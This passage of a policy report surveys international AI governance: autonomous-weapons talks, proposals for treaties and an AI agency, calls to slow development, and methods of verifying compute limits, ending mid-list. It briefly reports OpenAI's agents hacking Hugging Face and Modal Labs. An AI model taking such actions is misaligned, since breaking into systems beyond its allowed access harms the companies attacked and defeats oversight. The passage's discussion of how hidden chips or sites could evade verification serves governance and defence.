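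States could combine the two approaches by putting the prohibition in a treaty, which could take years to amend, and the tests in a technical annex, which experts could update as often as the models change. Some of the technical work has begun. In March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons published a report that begins to list the ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons. Until good tests exist, governments could also put the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by a group of Chinese and Western scientists, recommends that developers convincingly demonstrate that their systems will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous experiments or mathematical proofs. Regulators could then act without first finding a breach, though few developers could yet meet such a demand for a frontier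 model.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing a prohibition on autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, longer than any other limit on AI. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the definition depends on what the weapon does. A drone whose pilot chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

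The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision, unlike in the General Assembly.

The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons with the support of most countries, 152 in 2023 and 166 in 2024. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in its disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). These resolutions are not binding, and although a new protocol could be, the objecting states can block it.

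By the autumn of 2026 the convention's expert group had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's review conference in November start negotiating a binding text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November.

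States agreed to let the expert group spend two more years developing an instrument, and the group will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that states had decided it was enough to keep talking.

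Both descriptions are accurate. States failed to agree on a treaty in November because those developing these weapons did not want a binding commitment to limit them. Vague definitions were not the obstacle, since the experts had agreed on the elements of a text. In 1995, the convention's members banned blinding laser weapons under the same consensus rule, before armies had come to depend on them. Red lines in general are probably easier to agree on while no powerful state has much to give up.

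Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as some observers and former military officials now suggest. Coalitions of smaller states produced the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons in this way, without the largest military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage its members from buying them and put some pressure on other states. But the American, Russian and Israeli governments would be free to stay out.

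### What Trump and Xi agreed

Two days before the conference ended, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reportedly reached an understanding on the same subject. The main account comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC about it on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the understanding in at least two different ways. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

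The broad formula would require a human to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the narrow one would let a general approve an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

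According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding. In the passage that Rediff (2026) quotes, the Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", and did not mention military decisions. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons covers much less but is better documented, because both governments published it. The points that Washington and Beijing put in writing in 2026 concern communication. They are the planned channel for AI incidents and a memorandum on crisis contacts between their armed forces, which they agreed in September to sign, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

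An oral understanding can still be useful if both leaders pass it on as an order to their commanders. But other states would have no text to cite if they suspected a breach, and a future president could deny that the understanding existed. The positions the two governments take in the expert group in Geneva could show what they meant. If they accept Bessent's broad formula, they can support a rule there requiring human involvement in every decision to attack. If they meant only major operations, most of the weapons under discussion would remain legal.

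## Proposals for an international AI agency or treaty

Nobody is responsible for interpreting or checking what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. Many people would give such work to an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes nuclear safety standards and inspects civilian nuclear sites. Guterres expressed support for the idea in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The phrase can refer to four quite different institutions:

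- a standard-setter, which writes safety rules and helps governments apply them
- an inspector, which checks whether governments or companies follow the rules
- a joint research laboratory, where scientists from many countries build or study AI together
- a body that limits development, which can forbid the training of systems above a certain level

The IAEA does the first two jobs. It does not develop nuclear technology for its members, as a joint laboratory would, and it has never had the power to stop the United States or Russia from building a bomb. An agency meant to halt the development of superintelligence would therefore need much more power than the IAEA has.

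The framework Guterres proposed in Barbados and the institution Finland and Norway suggested are closer to standard-setters, and neither could order a developer to stop.

### Four institutional models

Ho and colleagues divide the possible work among four bodies. The first, a Commission on Frontier AI, would build scientific consensus, which is roughly what the Scientific Panel now does. The other three would do more than assess evidence.

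An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The lightest monitoring would be self-reporting by governments, as under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter organisation would review national regulators, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, and the strictest would inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues would like its rules to cover every country, especially those with frontier developers, but they accept that a smaller club could decide faster. States might join to get access to AI technology or compute, or because members restricted imports of AI from countries outside the scheme. This kind of influence has some precedent, since many countries that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force follow its rules on money laundering.

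A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries that companies serve badly. Its members could make access conditional on accepting safety rules. But the most useful general-purpose systems may also be the most dangerous to distribute.

An AI Safety Project would be a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Risk-conscious governments such as those of the United States and Britain would probably start it with companies and civil society groups, and recruit more countries later. It would need to study frontier models, which companies have commercial reasons not to share. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can design many safety tests using only a model's ordinary interface. Research on a model's inner workings requires the weights, but an older model may be good enough. They also worry that the project would draw safety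 researchers away from the companies where they can do the most good.

Such a laboratory would not slow anyone down, because its members could go on racing at home while their scientists cooperated abroad.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. National regulators would license and inspect companies, and the organisation would check whether each country's regulation met an agreed minimum standard. This would keep international inspectors away from the trade secrets of frontier laboratories, which should make the scheme easier for the American and Chinese governments to accept. A country without enough inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

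Certified countries would penalise uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop selling them specialised chips. To be certified, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law. National law would then impose the punishment automatically, and states would have to act together to prevent it, whereas normally they must act together to punish a violator and each would rather leave it to the others.

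The threat of import bans would probably not work against a major AI power. If the United States lost its certificate, European governments would have to ban much of the software their own companies use, and they might well change the law instead. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an engineer had used uncertified AI to design a washing machine. The threat is more credible against a small country that wants to attract developers with lax rules. Trager and colleagues deliberately exclude AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence agencies, because they expect military arms control to be slower and harder.

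### How states came to control nuclear technology

The first plan for international control of nuclear energy was far more radical than the IAEA. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, produced in March 1946 by a committee set up by the American government, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines. The committee rejected relying on inspections of national programmes because it thought rivalry between nations would make inspections fail.

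Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the UN that June. He added that violators should be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

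The IAEA, founded in 1957, was a much more modest institution. It promoted civilian nuclear technology and inspected materials and plants that states placed under its supervision. Its inspections became far more important after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology.

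The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and it probably kept some countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It did not stop India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, or North Korea, which joined and later left.

For decades, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the materials governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. In 1997, 40 years after the agency was founded, its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access at short notice to places a government has not declared, and wider rights to take environmental samples. Each state decides whether to accept it.

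### The argument from precedent

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, use this history to judge which kinds of AI agreement the major powers might accept. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The apparent exceptions are weaker than they look:

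- Major powers banned biological weapons in the 1970s, but they already had nuclear weapons, which were a better deterrent.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in orbit, which had little military value, and did not restrict their development.
- The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, when the technology did not work well. The United States left the treaty once it looked more promising.

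The multilateral option with the best record is what Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+". A small club of states keeps the technology, agrees on norms for using it and prevents its spread, while other countries receive some of the economic benefits. The club's members may offer security guarantees to states that comply and use export controls or threats against those that don't. Great powers like this arrangement because it protects their lead and spares them intrusive inspections.

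Non-proliferation would do little about a dangerous race among those still allowed to develop advanced AI. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, an extra warhead was worth relatively little, which made it easier to limit their arsenals. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation would suffice for AI if the incentive to take risks fell in a similar way, for example because developers found a reliable method of making advanced systems safe. If developers still see each more powerful system as worth the risk, those allowed to build them may cause a catastrophe themselves.

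They therefore also consider an international monopoly, in which one body controls the most advanced AI and nobody else may build it. This would revive the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody else had the necessary computing facilities, which is easier than judging what each facility is doing. But whoever captured the monopoly would have enormous power, and states would have to trust it with part of their security.

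The argument from precedent is informative but not decisive. There have been few technologies of this importance, and governments that sought nuclear weapons did not have to fear that the weapons themselves would escape their control. If leaders came to believe that a superintelligence would probably act against whoever built it, they would have a reason for restraint that no nuclear power had. Most leaders do not seem to believe this yet, so for now the precedents are probably a fair guide to their behaviour.

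Some features of nuclear control carry over to AI. A few companies supply the most advanced chips, so governments could monitor these chips somewhat as they monitor enriched uranium. Offering access to technology in exchange for restraint, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, could also attract countries without frontier developers. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme suggests that AI inspectors would need the right from the beginning to look for undeclared data centres.

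AI differs from nuclear technology in other ways. A thief can copy a model's weights but not a kilogram of plutonium. Private companies do most frontier AI development, and huge numbers of people use their products. The pace also differs. States took 22 years to get from the Baruch Plan to the NPT, while parts of the Scientific Panel's July 2026 report were out of date within ten weeks.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

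The most detailed proposal for a body that limits AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. Under the treaty, states would postpone superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

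The United States and China would lead a coalition that any state could join. These two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency the director-general could change the compute limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

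The draft would ban developers from using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would be strict even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would take roughly two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily but could hardly train a prohibited model in secret.

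That protection would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had previously taken about 80 times as many. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, probably its most controversial provision. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea, and expect this one to affect thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

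States that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision, while the coalition would deny chips to those that stayed out. Penalties would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project by other means. The draft is harsher than the NPT because it has to be more reliable. The NPT can count as a success even though four countries outside it have nuclear weapons, but on MIRI's assumptions the draft treaty would fail if anyone built even one superintelligence.

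Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its membership could be awkward because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

The draft concedes that the United States would lose its lead, that benefits would be delayed, and that governments could abuse the powers it creates. Another weakness has become more pressing since its publication in November 2025. The draft mainly restricts training, and it warned that this would not be enough once developers had trained systems that could substantially automate AI research, because states would then also have to control how people run those systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive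 wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. A treaty negotiated now would probably need the more invasive controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that argues for such a treaty. The book mostly argues that superintelligence built with present methods would be catastrophic, and gives much less support for the claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent this and that states must conclude one now. Scher and colleagues supply part of the missing argument by comparing their plan with alternatives such as a short pause, better defences and automated safety research. They argue for acting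 early because secret facilities and more widespread chips would make later controls harder to enforce.

| Proposal | Members | Duties of members | Powers of the body | Reasons to join | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: scientific commission | Many states, with independent experts | None specified | Publish assessments | Shared expertise | None |
| Ho and colleagues: governance organisation | Ideally all states | Adopt safety standards | Set standards, perhaps monitor | Technical help, access to AI or compute | Possibly import limits |
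| Ho and colleagues: access collaborative | States and companies | Contribute resources, perhaps accept safety rules | Buy, build and distribute AI | Access to advanced AI | Loss of access |
| Ho and colleagues: joint safety laboratory | At first a few governments, companies and civil society groups | Supply compute, staff and models | Conduct research | Shared results | None |
| Trager and colleagues: certification | All states that qualify | Regulate companies to a minimum standard | Certify jurisdictions | Access to markets | Import bans, perhaps chip controls |
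| Emery-Xu and colleagues: NPT+ | A club of AI powers, with others outside it | Prevent the spread of advanced AI | Few; the club's members enforce | Protected lead for the club, economic benefits for others | Export controls and other pressure |
| Scher and colleagues: halt | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China | Stop large training runs and some research | Track chips, monitor use, adjust limits | Safety, supervised use of chips | Sanctions, then disruption of projects |

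### Do treaties change what states do?

Nuclear treaties are a small and unusual sample. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies of the effects of treaties in general and combined the 82 best in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their negotiators intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties in those fields more effective.

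This counts against an AI treaty that consists of principles and reports, and it gives some support to proposals with penalties, such as certification backed by trade restrictions. But trade agreements may work well partly because each side benefits directly when it complies, and a safety treaty enforced through trade restrictions might not offer that benefit.

The study also has limits that matter for AI. Countries choose which treaties to join and may accept strong enforcement only where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Averages can hide a few very successful treaties. It is also much harder to estimate how many nuclear wars a treaty has prevented than to measure tariffs or emissions each year. A treaty against AI catastrophe would have the same problem, since its purpose would also be to prevent an event.

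States have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the early signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union. The convention requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people ways to complain and consider whether some uses need a ban.

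The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries people about transformative AI. It does not apply to national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which would exempt a frontier model during training. The rules apply fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party may choose other measures for the rest of the private sector. Parties report to a conference that cannot fine or sanction them.

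The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it had not done so by the end of 2025. Even once it is in force, its direct effect is likely to be modest, given what Hoffman and colleagues found about human rights treaties.

### Slowing development by agreement

In 2026, people inside AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. Anthropic wrote in June that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its agents, and the incident later prompted the Scientific Panel's first brief. The agents hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

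A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by early August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains that the tools would be available in case a slowdown became necessary; the signatories did not ask for an immediate one. A government could build the tools without deciding whether the signatories were right about the danger.

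Amodei went further on 12 September and called for AI development to slow down. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he had still considered a slowdown essentially impossible in January, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He said he had changed his position because AI was accelerating AI research and because of the Hugging Face incident. He thought that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that another year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

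His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

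The third step is the least developed and comes with conditions. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models against theft and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, again combines talks with China with export controls. Most of it outlines American legislation, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice for the company but too short to show whether rivals would follow.

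Critics doubt the motives and the method. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, from Homeland Security News Wire, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance before they sell shares to the public, and that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves. Elon Musk supported Amodei but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public while research continued, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not slow the automated research that worries Amodei most. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that arms control is an inadequate model. Anthropic had acknowledged that earlier verification systems took decades to build.

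Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China and said that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, one of his advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors (Axios, December 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, also attacked the September plan, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. This was not an official negotiating position, but it resembles the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan in 1946. Amodei wants the United States to keep its advantage in chips while asking China to accept limits, much as Baruch would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for some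 relief from export controls in exchange, which is the concession Amodei least wants to make.

The United States and China may be able to take a smaller step while both refuse to slow down. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity for verification together. None of this requires Trump or Xi to accept a limit now, and it would allow a limit to take effect sooner if they later wanted one. Anthropic's condition in June was that each laboratory "can verify that the others have actually stopped", and nobody can yet do that between the United States and China.

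## Verifying that states keep an agreement

Verification means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement, using methods the other parties can trust. Most limits on frontier AI would depend on it, because few governments will accept limits that a rival might be secretly breaking. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades.

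Suppose the United States and China promised each other advance notice of any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Verification would start when inspectors compared an American company's published figures for the size of its training runs with the number of chips in its data centres and the hours they had run. Publishing the figures is transparency, but without inspection the Chinese government has only the company's word for them. Testing the finished model for hacking skills is evaluation, and a safety institute that does this may learn nothing about how the company trained the model. Any sanctions for false figures would be enforcement.

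In nuclear control, different bodies handle verification and enforcement. The IAEA looks for violations and reports them, mainly to the Security Council, and governments decide how to respond, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. When an agreement limits what AI models can do, verification includes evaluating the models, and inspectors must also confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses.

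### Why most proposals start with chips

Developers need algorithms, data and compute to build AI. Baker and colleagues think governments can track AI chips with less intrusion than anything else, because algorithms and data take up little physical space and electricity has many other uses. Few companies make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

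An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 40% utilisation. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips. Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast at the same numerical precision, so the same run would need about 14,000 of them.

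| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | B200s needed for 90 days | Power for the H100s | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 140 | 0.3 MW | The ban in MIRI's draft treaty |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 1,400 | 3 MW | The European Union's AI Act |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 14,000 | 32 MW | A proposed update to the Act |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 140,000 | 320 MW | The bans in two other treaty proposals |

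A developer willing to wait 180 days would need half as many chips. The difference between the rows still matters a great deal for inspectors, because a run of 10²⁷ operations needs an industrial site with the electricity demand of a city, while the chips for 10²⁴ would fit in part of an ordinary building.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 H100s today would take about 10,700 in a year and 400 in four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability.

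They would also be under pressure to raise the threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. This is one reason some experts want to raise the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Raising it would reduce paperwork, but regulators would miss capabilities that now take less compute to achieve.

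Developers also use compute after the initial training, to train a model further on particular skills and then to run many copies of it or let each copy work longer on a problem. None of the compute that OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem would count towards a limit on the original training run. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training. Limiting how people run models would be even more intrusive, because inspectors would have to monitor chips that serve ordinary customers.

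Baker and colleagues accept that no compute limit can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They think verification should cover the largest uses of compute, in both training and running models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than MIRI's, and more plausible if algorithms keep improving at their current rate.

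### The layers of verification

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own survey reduces verification to three questions: where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. No single method is enough to answer all three, so most studies combine several.

| Method | What it can establish | Does it exist for AI? | Secrets at risk | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state or company claims to own and run | In some domestic laws | Few for chip counts, many for models and code | Little, once states agree |
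| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | Only as public estimates | Locations of military compute | Under a year, longer for chips already sold |
| Inspections | That declared chips are present and stay there | Not between states | Site layouts, perhaps models and code | Could begin at once |
| Remote sensing | That a large data centre exists | Yes | Little beyond what satellites already see | None |
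| On-chip mechanisms | What a chip has computed | Basic features and one pilot | Few if secure, many if hacked | About 5 to 8 years for new designs |
| Devices beside the chips | Whether network traffic and power use match the declared work | As designs | Data that pass through the device | Months to about three years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Yes, in limited forms | Anything staff reveal beyond the question | Little |

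Declarations give inspectors something to check. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks: confirming that the chips did the declared work, that this work complied with the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of the four, so strength in the other three does not make up for it. Governments have barely started on any of them. The European Union relies on compute figures that companies report themselves, as the United States did under a 2023 order that it revoked in January 2025. Ansari found no independent technical means of confirming such figures in the European Union, the United States or Britain.

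**A chip registry** would be fairly easy to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates one as highly feasible in under a year. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record new chips as they leave the factory. Chips already sold are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s in one project could perform 31 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Nobody has shown that such a project exists, but a registry that started only with new chips could miss one of that size.

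**Inspections** need no new technology. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count a random sample of chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. The obstacle is access. China's regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but the rules give no independent evaluator an ongoing presence inside a laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Staff are also scarce. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main American federal testing centre at $15 million and say China has no equivalent specialised body.

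**Remote sensing** works without the other state's permission, but it works best on big sites and cannot show what the chips are computing. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and none below. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. By this measure, a run of 10²⁶ operations at a single site would be visible today, but one of 10²⁴ would not. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a run matching the first one's capability would by then need only a third as many operations, which is already close to the limit of detection.

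Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds drop, the first part of verification to fail will be finding hidden sites. Even today, they would not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings, which also helps when developers spread a training run over several sites.

**On-chip mechanisms** could reveal the most. Some AI chips already have confidential computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to test a model confidentially. The pilot shows that the idea works between cooperating parties. It is much weaker evidence that the idea would work between hostile ones, because researchers with small budgets have broken the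 security features of leading chip companies. Fixing a hardware flaw could also mean replacing millions of chips.

Ansari examined 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as secure meters that count a chip's operations, are the least mature. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, it would fall by a factor of at least 400 before the mechanisms were in wide use. Ansari also fears that chip manufacturing will become less concentrated before the mechanisms are ready, though Koopmanschap and Barten think this is unlikely in the coming years.

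**Devices beside the chips** might arrive sooner, because engineers can make them simple and add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. It would record evidence of how the chips were used but could not find undeclared chips. Harack and colleagues think focused teams could design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years to develop a related device and another year to produce and install it. The longer estimate seems safer for equipment that two rival governments must trust.

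**Whistleblowers and interviews** can reveal violations because it is hard to keep a large group quiet. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues consider these the most readily available methods, but cannot say how reliable they would be, especially if a government chose a few loyal people for a secret project. They also warned in 2025 that automation would leave fewer people who know what a laboratory is doing. That concern is more serious now that AI writes most new code at the leading developers.

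MIRI's draft would also limit research. Such limits need different checks, since a new training method may require little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores these checks and acknowledges that publishing them could help anyone trying to evade the limits.

Overall, Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, which is discouraging for the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. States that wanted an AI treaty sooner would have to rely on access to each other's sites instead of new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors and cameras could often do what secure chips might do later, but states would have to let a rival's inspectors into some of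 their most valuable buildings.

### Checking and secrecy

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate rather than a scientific finding. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that states signed that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed on-site inspection.

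Other agreements show when this trade-off is mild and when it is severe. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, since nobody could hide a battleship under construction. New ways of checking missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. But the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification, partly because inspectors would see the trade secrets of ordinary biotechnology companies. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would learn how his security forces protected him.

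AI facilities, like biological ones, serve both civilian and military purposes and contain secrets worth billions of dollars. But the largest data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide. States could therefore probably agree to count chips at large sites well before they agreed to let anyone examine what those chips are used for.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to examine the work without revealing it:

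1. During training, the developer's equipment produces "commitments" to the data, code and model. A commitment is a short string that reveals nothing about a file but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
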